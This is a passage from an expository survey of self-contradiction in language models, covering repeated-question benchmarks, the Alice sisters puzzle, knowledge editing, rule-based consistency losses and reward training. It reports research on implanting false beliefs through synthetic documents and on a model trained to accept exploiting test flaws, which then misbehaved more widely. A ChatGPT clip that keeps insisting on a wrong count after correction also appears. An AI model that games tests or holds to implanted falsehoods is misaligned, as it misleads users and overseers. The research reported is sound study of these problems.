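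The test of negation has a similar weakness. A model passes if it gives a probability above 0.5 that exactly one of "is a dog" and "is not a dog" is acceptable, and the pass rates were between 15.9% and 23.1%. But a model with q = 0.3 for "dog" after "is a" and 0.01 after "is not a" strongly prefers the true sentence and still fails, because its score is only 0.30. These failures therefore need an explanation other than noise, which may be that next-token probabilities measure what people are likely to write rather than what the model would say is true if asked.

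## Repeating an easy question and checking one's own answer

Most tests of consistency compare a model's answers to different questions. A simpler way to catch a contradiction is to ask one easy question several times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts, and 316 of them include an image. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code.

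### Sixteen right answers

The first score, pass@1, is accuracy on a single try. Family pass@4 is the share of families that a model solves at least once in repeated attempts, and family pass⁴ is the share that it solves every time. According to Faisal, family pass⁴ requires 16 right answers, four to each of the four prompts. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also refers to 16 right answers in a row.

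The strict score builds on an earlier one by Yao and colleagues, which uses all of a model's tries to estimate the chance that four tries would all be right. If one of six answers to a prompt is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers exclude it, so the estimate is 1/3. If the exam uses the same formula, a model that gets one of the 24 answers in a family wrong loses two thirds of its credit for that family.

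The five best models got 96 to 98% of individual answers right and solved every family at least once. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. (*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) gives the average as 85.6%.) Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it solved nearly 99% of the families at least once.

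If a model's errors were independent, requiring all 16 answers in a family to be right would lower its score much more than it lowered the best models' scores. A model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right in 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. Astra's accuracy on a single try was 97.8%, which would give 70%, but it scored 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small part of the exam, much as errors in long sums are concentrated at borderline carries.

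If Astra made no mistakes in 92.4% of the families, all its errors, which are 2.2% of its answers, would fall in the remaining 7.6%, or about ten families. It would be wrong 29% of the time in those families.

Two very different kinds of behaviour could produce these numbers. A model might give the same wrong answer every time to about one prompt in each of the ten families, and never contradict itself when someone repeats the question. Or it might make errors at random on all four prompts, and contradict itself often. (Getting one prompt wrong and a variation right is not a contradiction, because the two usually have different answers.)

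Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two family scores the Family Reliability Gap and present it as the distance between a model's best performance and its reliable performance. How much the gap shows about ability depends on what counts as solving a family "at least once". If one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, a perfect family pass@4 score doesn't show that a model can answer every prompt, because a model that always fails one of the four can still pass. Under the same rule, a model that got each answer right only 20% of the time would solve 97% of families (1 − 0.8¹⁶).

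### Why the exam says little about arithmetic

Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Rojas reports that in 31% of wrong answers the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in 23% it miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

Only 228 of the prompts, in 57 families, contain only text. They make up 42% of the exam. Errors of perception can't occur without an image, so at most 27% of the wrong answers were on text prompts. If the same split holds for a model with 97% accuracy overall, it gets at most about 1.9% of the text prompts wrong (0.27 × 3% / 0.42). The split may be different for the best models, because weaker models made most of the errors.

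The basic arithmetic category covers whole numbers, money and simple addition. It has only 12 prompts in three families, so one difficult family would take a third off a model's score in that category. Another eight families test whether a model can manipulate symbols strictly by rule, which is closer to logic, but that is still a small sample.

The exam also can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed. In May and June 2026 they put each candidate seed question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. Even a question that every model gets wrong 1% of the time has an 18% chance of producing an error in 20 answers, so some seeds were probably included because of a rare error. Seeds also needed what they call "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look absurd.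 Choosing questions this way does make the exam good at finding weaknesses.

People aren't perfect on these questions either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, lower than that of the best models. A person who made independent errors at this rate would get 16 answers right in a row only 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster on certain questions too, so the true figure is likely higher. Still, a question counts as "easy" here if most people get it right, even if they wouldn't do so every time.

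### Alice's sisters

A problem that uses only words and small numbers avoids most of these difficulties. In one such problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models on four versions of this problem that differed only in the numbers, none larger than 7.

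GPT-4, from 2023, answered each of the four versions 60 times with each type of prompt. It got one version right almost every time and another almost never, whether the prompt encouraged it to think first or told it to write only the number. With the prompts that allowed it to write out its reasoning, it averaged 48% over the four versions. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most of the other models scored below 40%, and several never gave a right answer.

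Asking one version of the question repeatedly would not have exposed the problem, because GPT-4's answers to the easiest and hardest versions were stable. Majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one, doesn't help either. Nezhurina and colleagues found that the most common answer was wrong on the versions with low scores.

They also checked whether the models had trouble with small numbers or family relations. They kept the first sentence of the problem and changed the question:

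| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N |

On the last three questions, the large differences between versions mostly disappeared, and even models that had scored close to zero on the original problem did well.

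The question about the total number of girls is especially useful for judging consistency. The sisters of Alice's brother are all the girls in the family, so the first two questions must have the same answer. A model that correctly counts the girls but gives the brother a different number of sisters has contradicted itself. It can add 1 to M, and it counts Alice when asked about the girls, but it fails to count her when asked about her brother's sisters.

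Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models don't recognise the structure all four versions share. That explanation fits the results better than a single wrong rule does. A model that always left Alice out would answer M and get every version wrong, so the numbers must affect how GPT-4 approaches the problem. But four versions are too few to show which numbers cause trouble or why, and the researchers name the lack of variety as the main limitation of their approach.

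### Learning the puzzle instead of the method

The researchers published the original problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out the following month, got nearly every version right, even when Bob replaced Alice. Its score fell sharply on a new problem with both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that its training data included the original problem.

To see whether leaked examples could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on versions of the original problem. Its answers to that problem went from almost all wrong to almost all right, and it did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. It still did badly on the problem that includes both of them. Leaked examples could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. A month is also very little time for a published problem to get into the training of a new model.

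For reasoning models, the researchers used newer problems, including one in which male and female friends take the place of brothers and sisters. The table compares accuracy on that problem with accuracy on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems at an advanced high-school level, both in per cent:

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
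| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.1 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 10.7 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

All these models do well on MATH-500, so that score doesn't predict how they do on the friends problem. The last row is odd because s1.1-32B, which was developed from a Qwen model of the same size, got the best score. A 99.7% failure rate is too high to be explained by occasional slips. The model may be misreading the problem in the same way every time.

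Reasoning models still did much better than models that don't reason first. Averaged over the friends problem and two harder ones, the largest non-reasoning models scored well below 20%, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied little between versions of the same problem. These models all date from 2024 and early 2025. The text prompts in Humanity's First Exam suggest that the best models of late 2026 make far fewer errors of this kind, but a handful of prompt families isn't enough to show that the models no longer make them.

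### Three e's in "seventeen"

Contradictions within a single conversation should be the easiest to avoid. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video, posted in September 2026 by a content creator known as Husk, in which ChatGPT's voice mode contradicted itself. Husk asked how many e's are in "seventeen", and ChatGPT said three. It then spelled out the word, with all four e's, and repeated that there were three. Husk pointed out the mistake several times, and at one point ChatGPT seemed to give up. When Husk asked whether it now agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three."

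In the conversation, ChatGPT agreed that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee told Husk in a reply that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question on to a stronger one, but it had not done so in the video. Husk asked why the user's objection didn't trigger this, and the employee called that a good point.

The model spelled "seventeen" correctly, so spelling was evidently not the obstacle. It still had to count the e's, and it kept no running tally as it spelled. Its earlier answers may have made things worse, because a next-token predictor continues the text it is given, and in that text the speaker had repeatedly answered "three".

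The video shows that a user can point out an explicit contradiction more than once without getting the model to correct it. Landymore takes it as a reminder that chatbots are as prone as ever to getting simple questions wrong, but one clip of an older model is not enough evidence for that.

### Writing the same sentence twice

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, found self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote when asked to describe people and things. This much-quoted figure does not measure how often a sentence conflicted with another sentence in the same description.

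The researchers started with a request such as "Please tell me about William T. Freeman", a computer scientist. ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. A small program split this sentence into a subject (he), a relation (was born) and an object (the date). The researchers then gave ChatGPT the text before the sentence, the subject and the relation, and asked it to write the next sentence and fill in the missing object. This time it wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.

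A model acting as analyser then compared the two sentences, explained whether they contradicted each other and gave a verdict. A reader of the original description would have seen only one of the two dates, so the contradiction is between two attempts at the same sentence, like the answers 2 and 3 to the question about DEEPSEEK. Such a contradiction shows that the model had no stable answer, even though the description it wrote may have been coherent.

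In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, so keeping one of them would often leave an error in the text. Mündler and colleagues instead had the model delete the conflicting details, which left only the statement that Freeman was born in the United States. Repeating this removed up to 89.5% of the contradictions. The resulting text contained less information, although they report that it stayed informative.

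The method doesn't need a reference text, which is useful because the researchers could not check 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions against Wikipedia or other text online. But it can't detect an error that the model makes both times. The 17.7% figure also comes from a 2023 model recalling facts about people and products, so it would be a poor guide to how often a current model contradicts itself about a sum.

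### Answering a question and judging the answer

A model can also contradict itself by rejecting an answer it has just given. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report that ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7+8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. They call the model a generator when it answers a question and a validator when it checks an answer. Across their tasks, GPT-4, the best model at the time, was consistent between the two roles in only 76% of cases.

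Two years later, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues looked for similar failures with concepts in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't. Overall, the models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them. The researchers call this "Potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, because a good definition suggests an ability that isn't there. As with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, being able to describe a method is separate from being able to use it.

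*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, by Marina Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig, applies the idea to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A model reads a question from an existing benchmark and names the concept behind it, such as Bayes' rule. It then produces something with a given property, for instance a valid example of the concept. In a separate call, the same model judges whether the result has that property. The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 such tests.

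A model that guesses will agree with itself half of the time on a yes-or-no question, and less often when there are more options. The researchers therefore adjust the scores for chance:

adjusted score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. A negative score means the model disagreed with itself more often than a guesser would.

The models mostly recognised their own valid examples, with an average score of 0.89. If chance is 50%, they agreed with themselves about 94% of the time. They did less well when they produced something that was *not* an example and then judged it, with an average score of 0.67. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on this task.

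One of the hardest tests resembles the problems with negation. The model has to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right answer, and then solve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 0.31, GPT-5.1 0.20 and GPT-5.2 0.13. With four or five options, a score of 0.13 means that GPT-5.2 picked "None of the above" about a third of the time. These scores come from few questions and have standard errors of 0.15 to 0.21, so the order of the last three models could easily be due to chance.

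A low score doesn't show which of the two steps went wrong. If GPT-5.2 tried to remove the right answer from a question but left it in, it was correct to choose that answer afterwards. Similarly, Mistral Large may have been bad at inventing false examples or at spotting them. An answer key would distinguish these cases, though Mancoridis and Hitzig see it as an advantage that their tests don't need one.

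### When a model approves its own mistakes

A model that agrees with itself more often is not necessarily safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig took medical cases in which language models had made physician-confirmed mistakes, and measured how often each of the ten models repeated those mistakes. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in benchmark accuracy.

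How often a model agrees with its own answers is a poor measure of how well it checks them. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right and then checks each one. If the check is also right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those in the answers, the model catches 90% of its mistakes and approves 82% of its answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the check instead relies on the same misconceptions as the answers, the model approves every answer and catches no mistakes.

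The independent check also has a drawback. It rejects 18% of all answers, and half of those are right. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Developers want a model to apply a concept the same way when it writes and when it reviews, because otherwise its objections mean little, but a reviewer that shares the writer's misconceptions won't notice the errors they cause. Training that rewards a model for agreeing with itself has the same problem.

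The example explains why a consistent model may fail to notice its mistakes, but not why it would make more of them, as the medical cases seem to show. Part of the reason could be that the cases consist of mistakes particular models had made. If some of those models, or closely related ones, were among the ten, they would be likely to repeat those mistakes. Ten is also a small number of models for comparing consistency with anything else, and medicine has many more widespread misconceptions than arithmetic.

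In arithmetic, a model can make its check more independent by using the inverse operation. After answering 95 to 36+59, it can work out 95−59 and see whether it gets 36, instead of redoing the sum. Nikankin and colleagues found that addition and subtraction rely partly on different neurons. A fault that affects the sum is therefore less likely to affect the check.

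## Fine-tuning on corrected facts and on consistency rules

Developers can train a model on correct answers instead of relying on it to detect its own errors. If a model outputs 94 for 36+59, they can fine-tune it on "36+59=95" until it gets the sum right. To be consistent, it must then also output 95 for 59+36 and 36 for 95−59. The loss is computed only on the training text, so any improvement on these related questions is a side effect.

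This side effect can be large. For example, fine-tuning on 8,000 number comparisons taught small models to compare numbers they hadn't seen. But correcting a single fact gives a model much less to generalise from.

### How far one correction spreads

A single layer of a network shows why a correction reaches some questions and not others. Suppose the layer multiplies its input h by a table of weights W. A training step on one example adds ηghᵀ to W, where g is the direction in which the output should move, η is the step size and hᵀ is h written as a row. For another prompt, with input h′, the layer's output then changes by

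ηg(hᵀh′) = ηg(h·h′).

The number h·h′ is large when the two inputs point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. If h is (1, 0), a prompt with h′ = (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the change and one with h′ = (0, 1) gets none. So a correction spreads to prompts that the network represents similarly, whether or not logic connects them to the corrected fact. (In a real network, training also changes the earlier layers, and therefore the inputs.)

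A model fine-tuned on a fact in one wording can fail to recall it when the prompt is worded slightly differently. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a 410-million-parameter model the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of the countries tested, but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly. Training it four times as long made no difference.

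A second model was trained identically on these capitals, but it had previously learned other capitals in five different forms, including questions and commands. It got 97.7% right in the list form, which wasn't one of the five. It still got 63.9% right when the earlier training paired every country with the wrong capital. The first model had therefore learned the new facts but couldn't retrieve them in the list form. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the familiar wording, its accuracy on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%.

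The models tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Large chat models were trained on facts in many forms, so a colon is unlikely to disrupt their answers this badly.

How well a model generalises from a new fact is also related to how it represents what it already knows. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent and fine-tuned models to answer "crab" for Paris, for example. They then tested whether the models also answered "crab" for Munich. Across 70 relations of this kind and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the models generalised best when a linear probe could easily read the original relation, such as a city's continent, from their activations before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. Whether a model could state the original fact was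 a weaker predictor. These correlations don't show that making facts easier for a probe to read would improve generalisation.

### Ripple effects

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in a trained model, often by adjusting a few of its weights directly. If a model learns that Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, its answer about where he lives should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such further changes ripple effects. They devised six tests for them. If an edit gives the singer Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, then

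- Prince must also be Nicholas's sibling,
- Nicholas's profession must count among the professions of Prince's siblings,
- Nicholas must be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince,
- the edit must also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson",
- Tyka Nelson must still be Prince's sibling, and
- Prince's mother must stay the same.

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The scores for three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, in per cent, were:

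| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implications | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object (Nicholas's profession) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject (the founder) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts left unchanged (Prince's mother) | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Across all the edited models, which had up to 20 billion parameters, average scores on the six tests were between 38% and 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to aliases. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical implications was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more consequences to update.

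Only some failures are contradictions. In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on GPT-2, the model kept its old answer, which conflicts with the edit, in 27% of cases. In 31% it gave an answer like "unknown". The rest were other wrong answers or unrelated text.

The last row of the table shows a different problem. The edits spoiled about six in ten of the answers they should have left alone. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) notes that edits can spread to seemingly unrelated facts that are close together in a model's internal representations. The formula for a single layer also predicts this.

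Models did much better when Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. With LLaMA 7B, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) similarly reports that fine-tuning on the premises of syllogisms gave results somewhat above chance, while putting the premises in the prompt worked much better. Fine-tuning also improved when the training text included inferences the model had drawn from premises in the prompt. So a model may be able to work out the consequences of a fact even though training on the fact alone doesn't teach it those consequences.

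### Teaching a fact through 40,000 documents

More recent methods put many of a fact's consequences into the training text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 40,000 documents about each of 24 false facts. The documents, which included news articles and textbook passages, were written as if the fact were true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time, mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some of the false facts were plausible, such as one about a golfer's decision in 2022, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

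The researchers measured "belief depth" by whether a model uses the fact in related tasks and defends it when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements. To test the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

Fine-tuning on documents did well on all three parts, except with the most absurd facts. The models mostly kept to the implanted facts even when told they had been fine-tuned on something false, or when another model argued against them for four turns. Longer reasoning didn't weaken the implanted facts in a separate test on Qwen3-32B. AlphaEdit, a newer method of editing weights directly, did poorly throughout. Putting the fact in the prompt worked well for related tasks, as it had for Cohen and colleagues, but the models often abandoned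 it when challenged.

Fine-tuning can create a contradiction by adding a new answer without removing the old one. In the gravity example, the fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find what was wrong with a text that stated this law, it correctly said the law was false.

The model may not have worked out all the consequences itself, despite the good results on related tasks, because Slocum and colleagues based the documents on a detailed description of the imagined world that included implications of the false fact. They also found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of that description. But they were implanting falsehoods that conflict with the rest of what the model has learned. A true correction should be easier to integrate, because the model's other knowledge supports it.

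A model can also pass such tests while its old associations still affect it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used about 56,000 documents to teach the same 70-billion-parameter model that exploiting flaws in a test is acceptable. The model defended this view under questioning and in debate. But when further training taught it to exploit such flaws, it also began misbehaving in other ways, as if it still associated the practice with bad conduct. Documents that introduced a new association, rather than replacing an old one, did steer later training as intended. This experiment was about an attitude, not a fact, but the gravity example fits the same pattern.

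### Turning a rule into a loss

Developers can also train a model on the rule that connects facts instead of writing out each consequence. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask a model yes-or-no questions and record the probability of "yes". They then add up the probabilities of every combination of answers that satisfies a rule.

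The rule "if A, then B" fails only if the model says yes to A and no to B. Let p be the probability of yes to A and q the probability of yes to B. If the two answers are independent,

P(rule holds) = pq + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p(1 − q).

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log[1 − p(1 − q)].

It is zero if the answers are certain to satisfy the rule, and grows without limit as they become certain to break it.

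Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a robin is a bird" and 0.6 to "a robin has wings", and the rule is that birds have wings. The rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45. (Without independence, the same two probabilities would allow a failure rate anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40.) Training can halve the failure rate in two ways:

| | Is a bird | Has wings | Rule fails | Loss |
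|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Second probability raised | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| First probability lowered | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Raising the probability that a robin has wings and lowering the probability that it is a bird give the same loss, but the second change makes the model less accurate about biology. The starting probabilities determine which change is larger. Let p be the probability that a robin is a bird and q the probability that it has wings. If the model computes each probability from a separate log-odds score, training raises the score for wings q/(1 − p) times as strongly as it lowers the score for being a bird. Here p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, so the ratio is 6. If p had started at 0.6 and q at 0.1, the ratio would be only 1/4, and training would mainly lower the probability that a robin is a bird.

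A model that answers no to every question satisfies every rule of the form "if A, then B". Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining a consistency loss with an ordinary loss on correct answers. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that the rules it states for itself predict its behaviour. Here too, training can achieve consistency in two ways, by changing the behaviour or by changing the stated rule.

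Calanzone and colleagues deal with the problem by fixing A at its known truth value. If their database lists "a robin is a bird" as true, only yes to both questions counts as a success, and the loss becomes

−log(pq) = −log p − log q.

In the example, this loss is 0.62, and lowering p now increases it. But it is the same as the ordinary loss for training the model to say yes to both questions. So when A is known to be true, training on the rule amounts to fine-tuning on an answer derived from the rule.

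The same method works for other rules. For example, a model should give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. If it says yes to the statement with probability p and to the negation with probability r, it follows this rule with probability p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r.

### Results on new entities

In their first experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil. They tested it on 85 others, mostly animals and plants. The table compares the ordinary loss with the rule loss. The fact score (F1) runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses true facts or accepts false ones. The rule score is the share of implications that the model's answers satisfy, counting only those whose first part the model accepts.

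| Facts used in training | Ordinary loss: facts | Ordinary loss: rules | Rule loss: facts | Rule loss: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those on the "if" side of rules | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Before training, the model scored 0.81 on facts and 0.83 on rules. The large gap in the first row mostly reflects a failure of ordinary training, since about 90% of the facts are false and the model learned to answer no to nearly everything. With 10% of all facts, ordinary training already did slightly better on facts than the rule loss. The comparison is also uneven, because only the rule loss used the rules. A fairer baseline would first apply the rules to the known facts, then fine-tune on the resulting answers in the ordinary way.

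This experiment tested new entities, but the general rules were the same as in training. A second one, with Llama 2 7B, also tested rules that were not part of the training:

| Training | Facts | Implication | Contrapositive | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
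| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| None (Llama 2 70B) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Training on implications alone gave nearly perfect scores for facts and implications, but it also led the model to give the same answer to a statement and its negation in 99% of cases. If the model said that an albatross is a bird, it would usually also say that an albatross is not a bird. The training examples rewarded correct answers only to positive statements, so none required the model to take "not" into account.

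Training on both rules lowered accuracy on facts somewhat but gave the best overall balance. It also raised the score for contrapositives from 0.47 to 0.84, although the training data included no contrapositives. This makes sense because the contrapositive follows from an implication once a statement and its negation always get opposite answers. The improvement also carried over to new answer words. Training used two pairs of words, such as "true" and "false", and the fact score was between 0.73 and 0.80 with each of the four pairs tested.

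On a different database, the researchers trained the model on six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 more specific ones. The fact score rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and the implication score from 0.41 to 0.80, but the contrapositive score fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

A final test used chains of reasoning about science, for example that ice keeps its mass when it melts because phase changes don't alter mass. The model trained on implications satisfied 98% of the steps, compared with 59 to 87% for the original model, depending on the length of the chain. But every statement in this test is true, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score. The trained model answered yes to 97% of the statements when the answer words were "yes" and "no", so its score is weak evidence that it had learned to follow new chains of reasoning. The model trained on both rules answered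 yes less often and satisfied 68 to 69% of the steps.

### The cost of facts and the cost of rules

Correcting facts individually makes sense when no rule could supply the answer, such as which team a footballer plays for. It takes more work when a fact has many consequences. Cohen and colleagues had an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit, even though they only considered facts within two steps of the edited one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes editing a fact together with its neighbours, but a person or program still has to identify those neighbours.

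A rule covers far more cases than a corrected fact. Calanzone and colleagues' 2,224 general rules produced about 14,000 specific implications for the seven training entities and 170,000 for the 85 test entities. Preparing a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds, and training needed a single graphics processor. Training on rules adds no computation when the model answers questions. Macaw took 2,405 seconds to answer the test questions, compared with 3,669 when a separate solver repaired its answers.

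But someone has to supply correct rules in advance, and a false rule would spread errors just as widely. Rule training also raised Llama 2's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text, from 52.3 to 62.2, though ordinary fine-tuning raised it more, to 116.9.

Arithmetic should suit this approach, because a program can generate any number of true instances of a rule such as a + b = b + a. The experiments used only yes-or-no statements, but the loss extends easily to sums. If a model assigns each possible answer s the probability P(s) in one order and Q(s) in the other, the two answers agree with probability Σ P(s)Q(s), and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose that for 36+59 the model assigns 95 a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, and assigns the remaining probability to 94. The answers then agree with probability 0.8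 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the loss is 0.58. The loss would be zero if the model always answered 95 or always answered 94, so the training data would still need to include some correct sums.

It is unclear how much rule training would help today's largest models. The largest model that Calanzone and colleagues trained, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 0.45 to 0.73 on facts and from 0.42 to 0.80 on negation. Jose and Stastny's 2026 experiment used a much larger model, but it relied on documents instead of a loss that enforces logical rules. A model that already gets nearly all such questions right has less room to improve, and its remaining errors may be in cases no one has thought to write a rule for.

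## Learning from a right-or-wrong reward

Training by reward, unlike training on rules, needs only a program that can check a final answer. For a sum, the program compares the model's answer with an answer key, and the only feedback is whether the answer was right.

### From a reward to an update

For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. The training software then changes the parameters θ by

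η × (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(answerᵢ | question),

where η is the step size and ∇ log p is the direction in parameter space that makes an answer more probable. The number Aᵢ, called the advantage, is positive if the answer should become more probable and negative if it should become less so. This is a policy gradient. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same formula, except that a person or another model has written the answers and A is always 1.

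Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which computes the advantage by comparing the answers in a group:

A = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

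The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so every token in a right answer gets the same +1.73, including those in any mistaken step that the model later corrected. The feedback carries at most one bit of information per answer, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long, and about 0.8 bits in the example.

A model also can't learn from correct answers it never produces. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer, and the other groups have no effect on training. This kind of training therefore mostly strengthens methods the model already uses sometimes.

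### Written addition against guessing

Suppose a model adds long numbers column by column in a quarter of its answers and gets 90% of those right. In the other three quarters it writes the result directly and gets 30% right. Its overall accuracy is 45%. The average advantage is then +0.90 for written addition and −0.30 for direct answers, so training makes written addition more common, although the reward depends only on the final answer. If the model ends up always writing out the columns, its accuracy doubles to 90% without any improvement in either method.

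Written checks, such as undoing a sum by subtraction, can become more common in the same way, because answers that the model has checked and corrected will be right more often. But the reward does little to encourage written steps or checks on sums that the model nearly always gets right without them.

The reward doesn't guarantee that the written steps affect the answer either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training sometimes made the answer depend less on those steps. But on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, and a measure of the reasoning's causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51. This fits the example above, since reasoning increases the reward only when the model needs it to answer correctly.

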